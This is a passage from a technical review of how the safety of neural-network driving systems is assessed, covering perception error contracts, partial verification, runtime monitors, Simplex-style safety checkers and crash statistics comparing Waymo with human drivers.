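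With the true values from the simulator, all 54 drives were safe. With the networks' estimates, only the nine drives in clear weather were safe, and all 45 in fog and rain ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 drives (73%) safe and kept the nine clear-weather drives safe. The 33 corrected drives took on average only 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception.

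In tests on new data, the true state was among the predicted states 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues found cases where it was not in the logs of all 12 drives that stayed unsafe after the correction, and they attribute the failures to these misses. That can't be the whole explanation, because results varied greatly between controllers that used the same networks and correction. With the simplest steering method, all 15 drives in bad weather became safe. With the Stanley controller, a variant of the rule in Hsieh and colleagues' study, 12 did, and with Pure Pursuit, which aims at a point further along the lane, only 6 did. The drives that became safe presumably contained misses too, and some controllers tolerated them better than others.

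The correction comes with a proof that the car stays safe, provided that the true state is always among the predicted ones and that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is plausible for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle at 24 metres will also stop for one at 33, but it can fail for steering. If the car might be a metre left of the lane centre or half a metre right of it, the first state counts as riskier, but steering right to correct it makes the second one worse. In one logged drive, the corrected car steered much more sharply than necessary where the bend tightened and the uncertainty grew. The proof is therefore more convincing for the distance to the car ahead than for the position in the lane.

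Under controlled conditions, the true value can fall outside the predicted set far less often. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), Sun, Yang and Mitra used a similar method to land a small drone on a marked pad indoors, and their sets missed the true position in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. Their statistical guarantee requires independent samples from the distribution the drone meets in use. Laboratory data can come close to meeting this requirement, but successive images from a car in changing weather do not.

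### A partial proof for an Audi network

Contract-based methods treat the network as a black box and sample its output. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues instead tried to prove properties of a full-size perception network that Audi had developed as a standby system. The network takes camera images and outputs the car's next waypoint and the direction the car should face there. Cheng and colleagues count this as direct perception, although a waypoint is closer to a driving decision than the distance to a lane marking.

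The goal was to prove statements such as "when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left." This was difficult because nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, and the network was too large for the available verifiers.

For the first problem, they trained a small classifier to recognise right bends from the values of the neurons in one of the network's last layers, rather than from the image. They used the classifier's answer in place of the missing definition. This also made the second problem easier, because the classifier and the network's output depend on the same late neurons. The verifier could ignore all the earlier layers and search for a combination of neuron values for which the classifier reports a right bend while the output points far left. If no such combination exists, the statement holds.

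The search needs limits on the neuron values. Bound propagation calculates them from all possible images, but these limits turned out to be too wide and led to counterexamples that no camera would record, such as images without any texture. Cheng and colleagues therefore took the limits from the training data. If a neuron's value stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 on all the training images, the verifier considered only that range. Separate ranges for each neuron were often still too loose, so the team sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between the values of neighbouring neurons. The data came from one section of the A9 motorway in Germany, in various kinds of weather.

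A new image can produce a value of 0.8, which the proof does not cover. A runtime monitor therefore has to check the neuron values during the drive and raise a warning whenever one leaves its range. This warning is useful even without a proof, because unusual values in the last layers suggest that the car has met something its training data lacked. However, an unfamiliar scene may well produce values inside all the ranges.

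Under these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight, and they suspect a weakness in the network itself. The unproved property matters more because, in a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that goes straight for 50 metres ends up 50²/(2 × 500) = 2.5 metres off its line, enough to leave a motorway lane.

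The proof also depends on the classifier. If the classifier misses a right bend, the verifier never checks that case. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it, and they give the statement a confidence of 1 − γ. When right bends are rare, this makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. If 2% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses a tenth of them, γ is only 0.2%, but the proof leaves out a tenth of right bends.

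The method failed for some conditions, such as vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, where the classifier did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that a network discards information it does not need for its output, so little about those vehicles remains in the last layers. This limits what anyone can prove about the network. It also means the network cannot reliably choose a safe waypoint when that choice should depend on a car in the next lane.

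### Hazards missing from the list

Error limits do not help with a hazard that affects none of the listed quantities, such as a mattress on the road when the controller receives only the distance to the car ahead. No contract would reveal the problem, because the model of the car used in the proof also leaves out the mattress.

Engineers can reduce the danger by choosing broader quantities. For example, *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) analyses a braking system that uses the distance to the closest object of any kind. The network still has to recognise the mattress as an object, but if it fails to, the result is now an error in a listed quantity, which testers can measure.

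They can also derive the list more systematically. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) starts from the minimum that any planner must do to drive safely. An object is relevant if it would force the car to act under these rules, and in doubtful cases the method counts it as relevant. A tester can then check whether the list covers every relevant object in a set of recorded scenes. The result is only as complete as the rules and the recordings. The method also deals only with moving objects, so it would not find the mattress.

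An end-to-end network receives the whole image and could react to something its developers never thought of, but the Fail2Drive tests give little reason to rely on this. The four strongest learned systems all failed when a wall blocked the road. A missing affordance is easier to find, because an assessor can read the list of affordances.

### Errors that persist

Isolated errors do little harm while the controller keeps correcting the car's course, but errors in successive images often have the same cause, such as fog that lasts for minutes or a truck whose unusual shape is visible in every frame.

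In the component-level analysis, the failure rate depends heavily on whether successive errors are independent. The analysis uses the number of estimates the network makes between the point where braking should begin and the last point where an estimate still helps. In the example with a range of 50 metres, these points are at 50 and 43.3 metres. The car covers the 6.7 metres between them in a third of a second, enough for three estimates, and a single correct one triggers full braking. If each estimate is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three are wrong once in a million approaches. If the estimate after an error is wrong 90% of the time, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about once in 120 approaches.

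Contracts partly answer this objection, since their correctness proofs allow any sequence of errors within the limit, however closely related. The objection still applies to estimates outside the limit. A conformance rate of 99% does not show whether the remaining 1% is isolated images or unbroken runs lasting whole seconds. Testers therefore have to measure errors on continuous recordings and count the long runs, as the five-image criterion in *The missing link* requires.

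### Readable outputs that the planner ignores

Many end-to-end networks now produce readable outputs alongside their planned path. Setting error limits on these outputs works only if the plan depends on them. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether it does in driving models that combine vision with language. These models write out their reasoning about the scene before they output a path. Removing the written reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. The reasoning seems to be a by-product of training rather than the basis of the plan. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that some planners hardly use their cameras.

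The objection applies to mixed designs like Waymo's, but not to *DeepDriving*, whose controller depends on its indicators. In a mixed design, an assessor can change a readable value and observe the plan. If the assessor cuts the reported gap to the car ahead from 40 metres to 20 and the planned speed stays the same, a limit on the error in that gap does nothing to make the plan safe.

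## Checks that run in the car while it drives

Tests and proofs are done before a car goes into service, so they can't cover a condition that nobody thought to include. A runtime monitor checks a network's inputs, internal values or outputs during the drive, and triggers a safe response, such as braking or handing control to a person, when something looks wrong. Some monitors estimate whether the camera images are unfamiliar or the network is uncertain. Others check whether the planned path is safe, regardless of what produced it.

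### Detecting unfamiliar images

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor for unfamiliar camera images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The team trained the autoencoder only on images from normal driving, so it rebuilds a sunny road well and a snowy one badly. SelfOracle measures the reconstruction error as the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images.

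To decide how large an error should raise an alarm, they fitted a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) to the errors from normal driving. If F(e) is the share of errors below e, and ε is the false alarm rate the engineers will accept, the threshold is

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon).$$

In one example, the average error is 0.038. Accepting 5% false alarms puts the threshold at 0.056, and accepting 1% puts it at 0.065. SelfOracle compares the average error over several recent images with the threshold, so a single odd image does not set off the alarm.

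Stocco, Calzana and colleagues trained three steering networks on sunny tracks in a simulator, then tested them at up to 30 mph in darkness, rain, snow and fog. They divided the drives into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came more than four seconds before the car hit something or left the road. The table gives the results for the version that detected failures best.

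| Accepted false alarm rate (ε) | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal driving | False alarms, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The false alarm rate is the percentage of windows not followed by a failure that still triggered an alarm. The paper's introduction gives a rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but its detailed results give 4.6%. With three-second windows, a 4.6% rate means about one false alarm a minute in good weather. The stricter setting reduces this to one every 25 minutes but misses almost half the failures.

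Predictions made six seconds before a failure were nearly as good as those made closer to it. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues warn that this may be a result of how the test was set up, because the altered conditions were present for most of each drive. The monitor may have detected the bad weather rather than the coming failure.

### Disagreement between copies of a network

A car can also fail in familiar conditions. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested monitors on 265 simulated failures. Some happened in bad weather, and others in sunshine to networks that researchers had deliberately trained badly. SelfOracle predicted 95% of the failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those caused by bad training, where the images looked normal.

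The best alternative Grewal and colleagues tested was a deep ensemble, in which engineers train several copies of the same network from different random starting weights and measure how far their steering angles differ. The copies tend to agree on images like those in the training data and diverge on others. The researchers also tested running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and ThirdEye, which looks for unusual patterns in the image regions that influence the steering. The first two columns of figures are averages for warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

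| Monitor | Alarms that were correct | Failures predicted | Failures predicted 3 s ahead | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 84% | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Random parts switched off, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 64% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 82% | about 105 times an ensemble's |

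These figures are probably optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues report each monitor's results at its best-performing alarm threshold. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often failures occur, and failures were common in these simulations. If a failure on real roads followed one in every 100,000 three-second windows, or about one per 83 hours of driving, SelfOracle at its stricter setting would raise about 200 false alarms for every failure. It would still miss nearly half the failures.

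An ensemble of fifty networks was practical because each took up only 4.7 megabytes. Current planners are far larger, so a car could run only a few copies. The copies can also make the same mistake, since they were trained on the same data. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that changed lanes during a right turn, did not react to the vehicle on its right and collided with it. The planner's uncertainty estimate did not rise before the collision.

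### Learning the signs of a coming failure

Instead of looking for unfamiliar images or disagreement, a monitor can learn from recorded failures. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built one for three planners in the Bench2Drive simulation, including UniAD and VAD. It reads the values that the planner computes internally for each nearby road user, for the car's own motion and for each piece of the map. It gives each of these N elements a risk score ℓ and combines the scores into

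$$g = \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n/\tau}\right).$$

Liang and colleagues set τ to 1. If nine elements score 0 and one scores 5, the plain average is 0.5 but g is 2.8, so one dangerous element keeps g high even among many harmless ones.

The monitor was trained on collisions, traffic violations and wrong turns from the planners' own drives, then tested on new routes. For the planner DriveTransformer, the threshold was set so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the images with no failure in the next two seconds. It then caught 50% of the failures, while a simple measure of how abruptly the plan changes caught 51%. Counting each missed failure as zero, the average warning was 0.70 seconds for the monitor and 0.63 for the simple measure. For the failures it caught, the monitor therefore gave an average warning of about 1.4 seconds.

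That is just enough for a car at 50 km/h to stop on a dry road, but the 5% false alarm rate is far too high for automatic braking. At 20 images a second, it would average one false alarm a second, though the alarms would probably come in bursts.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) question in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* whether a monitor needs the driving network's internal values. They trained monitors to predict when VAD's planned path would differ from the recorded one by more than two metres on average. They scored each monitor by the probability that it rates a bad plan as riskier than a good one, so guessing would score 0.5. A monitor that used 512 of VAD's internal values scored 0.868, while one that used only 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the turn command and the planned path scored 0.924. Combining the two sets brought no clear improvement, either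 for this error or for others, such as plans that touch the edge of the road.

These were errors on recorded data, so the result may not hold for crashes, but it weakens the case for reading the planner's internal values. Liang and colleagues' monitor was trained on failures, while the methods in their main comparison apparently were not, so its better scores may come from the training rather than from access to the planner. Not needing that access would be convenient for an assessor, because a monitor that needs only the car's motion and planned path can work with any planner.

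### A simple checker with a fallback

None of these monitors establishes that a particular path is safe. The Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed for control systems, is meant to do that. A complex controller does the driving while a simple, verified one stands by. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers define a set of safe states and, within it, a smaller recovery region from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The complex controller stays in charge until the system reaches the edge of the recovery region, and then the simple one takes over. The Boeing 777 has a similar secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits.

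The safety argument relies on the boundary, the fallback and accurate knowledge of the current state, not on the complex controller, so that controller can be an end-to-end network of any size.

For a car following another, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) supplies such a boundary. RSS is a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017. If every road user obeys them, no collision should occur. The minimum gap to the car ahead is

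$$d_{min} = \left[v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right]_+.$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

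Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of travel. If the rear car is also certain to brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap falls to 12.8 metres. These constants therefore determine whether the checker intervenes constantly in dense traffic or hardly at all.

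The formula also needs correct speeds and distances. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the perception system reports 20 m/s, the checker accepts a gap of 40.4 metres when 51.3 metres are required. If the perception system misses the car, the checker has no gap to calculate and approves the path. Jackson and colleagues note that RSS relies on the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify.

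### Evidence that a checker can confirm

According to Jackson and colleagues, a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor cannot do all three. For example, a monitor with its own simple perception might brake when 10% of the laser points come back from close by. It would miss a motorcycle that covers fewer points, but with a much lower threshold it would brake for snowflakes. Telling motorcycles from snowflakes takes complicated software.

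Certified Control leaves the complicated work to the main system. With each action, the main system must give a monitor a certificate containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings digitally, so the main system can choose among them but can't invent any. For driving straight ahead, the certificate contains a set of lidar points, each of which shows that nothing blocked the laser beam before it reached that point. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance and that the points cover the whole cross-section of the lane without large gaps. An obstacle within the stopping distance can then be at most as wide or as tall as the allowed gaps.

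Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti to represent snow. The main system left the confetti out of its certificates, and the monitor accepted the certificates because the remaining points were dense enough. The team then altered the main system so that it wrongly discarded the points on plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The monitor rejected the resulting certificate because it had gaps.

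The monitor had 32 lines of code, which the team verified by hand. The part of the system that produced the certificates had 2,162 lines, but all except 98 were general-purpose libraries, so the monitor was about a third as long as the purpose-written code in that part. The libraries would also need checking if safety depended on them.

Even a valid certificate can't rule out a tall but very thin object, and the monitor would treat a paper bag like a rock of the same size. The model car's scanner has 16 rows of beams two degrees apart, so the gaps between rows widen with distance. At 40 metres the rows are 1.4 metres apart, and a crouching child could fit between them. In traffic the simple distance check would also be too strict, because it treats a moving car ahead as stationary. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding the RSS rules to the certificates.

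### Letting the checker use the network's output

Perception Simplex, a related design, gives the checker its own lidar-based obstacle detector. The detector uses geometry instead of a neural network, so engineers can prove when it works. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, for example, it would detect an obstacle 0.8 metres tall from 30 metres away. Under the braking assumptions used earlier for error limits, this range allows a speed of about 55 km/h. If the main system misses such an obstacle, the checker stops the car.

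The checker has no lane information, however, so it also stops for harmless objects beside the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets it use the main network's estimates of lane positions. The checker then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

A simulation included a parked obstacle that the main network, TransFuser++, failed to notice. Each system drove ten times with the obstacle in its lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

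| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The tests took place in clear weather with no other traffic, and the proofs assume stationary obstacles and working sensors. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds for vehicles moving away from the car, but it does not cover crossing traffic or a pedestrian who steps into the road.

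Using the network's output weakens the protection when several things fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the car unsafe, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error also misleads the checker. If the network gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong, the probability of unsafe behaviour is

$$f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3.$$

With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, this is 0.7. It would be 0.5 with Perception Simplex and 0.9 without any checker.

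Bansal and colleagues allow the checker to use only outputs that are independent of the function it monitors. By their definition, lane detection and obstacle detection are independent if neither feeds into the other. That definition overlooks the possibility that a single cause makes both fail. TransFuser++ estimates lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar input, so fog could make both estimates wrong at once, and the checker gives weaker protection in that situation. Bansal and colleagues reply that wrong lane estimates are dangerous with or without a checker. But with the checker, even a lane error that would be harmless on an empty road reduces the car's protection against obstacles.

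### Waymo and NVIDIA on separate safety layers

Waymo says that pure end-to-end networks "run the risk of black box failures" and calls its own independent validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. According to Waymo, the layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is itself AI-based, drawing on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is unlikely to be a small checker that engineers could verify line by line. Waymo's description does not make clear whether the layer has its own perception. If it relies on the driving system's list of objects, it cannot detect a pedestrian that the driving system missed, though it can still catch a bad plan.

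In its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, NVIDIA favours end-to-end driving, which it says avoids overcomplicated pipelines. But it also lists "an advanced algorithmic safety layer" as part of its Halos safety system and recommends adding "high-quality uncertainty quantification and guardrails" to generative AI systems. The two companies therefore disagree more about how to build the driving system than about whether to check it. Neither says how much computing power its safety layer uses or how much unnecessary braking it causes.

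Jackson and colleagues are more sceptical of end-to-end learning. Certified Control assumes that engineers can justify the main system's design with a logical argument, and the paper says of a single network from sensors to actuators that "the dangers of this approach are clear". But its lidar certificate does not strictly need a planner that people can interpret, because a separate program could select points along whatever path the network proposes.

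End-to-end designs limit what a checker can do after it finds a problem. Bansal and colleagues wanted the checker to report a missed obstacle to the main system so that it could plan a way round, but TransFuser++ has no input for such a message, so the checker could only stop the car. They tested the idea with a different planner, which completed 29 of 39 drives (74%) with the obstacle in the car's lane.

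### What independence requires

A checker adds protection only if it works when the main system fails. Suppose the main system misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the checker misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same obstacle once in ten million. If half of the main system's misses have a cause that also makes the checker fail, both miss the same obstacle about once in 20,000. Improving the checker in other situations hardly changes that rate.

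Separate software is not enough, because two networks trained on the same recordings will tend to have missed the same situations in training. A checker that works on a different principle is less likely to share the main system's errors. For example, TransFuser++ drove into printed walls in the Fail2Drive tests despite having lidar, whereas a geometric lidar detector should have stopped the car. The two systems would still share the lidar, and a blocked sensor could disable both, so it would be safer to give the checker its own sensor.

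### What false alarms do to safety

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues describe false alarms as uncomfortable rather than dangerous, and Grewal and colleagues rank their monitors by a score that gives missed failures much more weight than false alarms. Treating false alarms as less serious is reasonable if an alarm only makes the car slow down gently. But Jackson and colleagues call emergency braking on an empty highway "clearly unacceptable". They also see a problem with handing over to a human driver, because people who only supervise become less attentive.

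A monitor that brakes hard for no reason once every 25 minutes, the rate of SelfOracle's stricter setting, would probably cause more collisions than it prevented. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s might brake at 8 m/s² with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. If the second driver takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 29 km/h.

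Engineers can reduce the harm by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A monitor for unfamiliar images can lower the speed or increase the following distance, and the car can reserve full braking for a confirmed obstacle in its path. Milder responses can still make drives longer. The drives that Synergistic Simplex completed took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone.

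## Crash statistics from cars in service

A fleet's crash record reflects the performance of the whole system, including the networks and the monitors that check them, and it includes any collisions caused by unnecessary braking. It doesn't depend on a simulator or a model of the car. But serious crashes are rare even with human drivers, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record is useful evidence of how safe it is.

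### How many miles a proof takes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated this distance for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}.$$

A record without deaths is convincing evidence that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers if cars no safer than humans would be unlikely to achieve it. For a probability of 5%, the fleet must drive n = ln 20/r miles without a death, or about 3/r, where r is the human rate of deaths per mile. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the fleet needs 275 million miles (440 million km) without a death. If one death occurs, it needs about 435 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

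Such a record would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Showing that they are better takes far more driving, because the two rates may be close together. A fleet with a true rate λ expects λn deaths in n miles, and chance makes the count vary by about √(λn). The measured rate therefore varies by about √(λ/n), which has to be small compared with the gap between λ and the human rate H. Kalra and Paddock's formula is

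$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2,$$

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20% safer than people, the formula gives 11 billion miles. If they are 5% safer, it gives 215 billion.

| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
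| A rate no higher than this, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a comparison based on injuries requires about one-seventieth of the distance. A large improvement also takes fewer miles to show than a small one. For cars 80% safer than human drivers, the formula is unreliable because it assumes dozens of events, but an exact calculation shows that a comparison based on deaths would require about 580 million miles.

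Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's cars have since come close to the 275 million miles, but mostly by carrying passengers, so the public took part in producing the evidence. The cars covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026.

### Waymo's own comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets. The rates in the table are crashes per million miles, and the counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

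| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If that benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The count may still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

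The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

The headline category also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it cannot be used to answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. Deaths may not have fallen by the same proportion as injuries, because the mix of crashes has changed and the share that are fatal may have changed too. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below.

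Waymo's researchers have published earlier comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study of about 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Other researchers can download the identifiers of the federal crash reports Waymo used and check how it classified each one.

### The Insurance Institute's study

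The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that companies have to file with the federal government, covering July 2021 to December 2024. These reports included incidents that few human drivers would report, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot.

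The researchers merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They excluded incidents that happened away from public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the written description whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the incidents where that did not happen. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

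The human baseline came from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and from federal estimates of the distance driven there. It covers 222 billion miles, compared with Waymo's 50 million. Teoh and colleagues excluded human driving on motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
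|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. For crashes with a nonfatal injury, the reduction was 81%, with an interval of 68% to 89%. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than the human drivers did. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city corrects for this and gives a similar overall reduction of 67%.

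Two crashes are too few to show almost anything about Austin. Even in San Francisco, 25 crashes are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 4% to 56%. Some categories are smaller still. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that figure was based on three crashes, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. In Waymo's later and much larger data set, injury crashes with cyclists were 86% below its benchmark.

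No Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the study, but this is also weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. At the human rate for these areas, 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected in 50 million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have none about a third of the time.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of what people would report. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the final sample, or 7.4 per million miles, so counting every contact would give Waymo a higher rate than human drivers. Counting only the 25 clear "yes" cases would put its rate 88% below theirs. The two rates would be equal if 203 of the incidents were reportable, which would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139. That seems unlikely, although the companies wrote the incident descriptions and blacked out parts of nearly all of them.

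The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because Waymo supplied the mileage and Teoh and Kidd had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But Waymo would have had to overstate the mileage about threefold to produce the whole difference. Teoh and Kidd also judged the incidents and built the human baseline themselves, which are the steps where a company could most easily favour its own product.

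The mileage estimates for human drivers also have problems. In Phoenix, the federal estimate fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, while the number of crashes hardly changed, so the human crash rate rose by more than a fifth. Teoh and colleagues suspect that a data error or a change in reporting caused the drop in mileage, and found that it did not alter their overall conclusion.

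Unnecessary braking would show up in the data as extra collisions from behind. Waymo's cars were struck from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. The uncertainty interval just includes no difference, so the data do not establish that Waymo's cars are struck less often, but they show no sign that unnecessary braking is a large problem.

### How much the human baseline matters

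Waymo and the IIHS use different baselines. Many crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark on the assumption that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Multiplying the benchmark by 0.68 undoes this correction. The table gives human drivers' injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
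| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for almost all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high even without the correction. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city. Waymo also uses a statistical model to give more weight to the parts of the city where its cars spend the most time. This is reasonable for a taxi service because crashes are more frequent in some districts than in others, but it makes the benchmark depend on the model.

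Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 90% below its own benchmark but only 48% below the IIHS baseline, which is probably too low for a dense city centre and does not adjust for unreported crashes. Across all five cities, removing only the correction for unreported crashes would reduce the difference between Waymo's injury crash rate and its benchmark from 82% to about 74%.

Both baselines are averages over all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate comparison but note that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not make a car "safe." If an attentive driver had half the average crash rate, Waymo's rate in the IIHS study would be 37% below that driver's, compared with 68% below the average.

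The vehicles differ too. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes many old ones, so the figures mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Comparing Waymo's cars with recent cars that have this feature would test the objection. It matters most to someone deciding whether to trust the driving network, because someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi cares about the safety of the whole vehicle.

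### Easier roads, empty cars and remote help

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Excluding motorways from the comparison removes only part of the difference between their roads and those human drivers use. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Slower roads should mean fewer serious injuries, though busy city streets may produce more minor crashes. Separating these effects would require the number of miles each group drove at each speed limit, which is not available.

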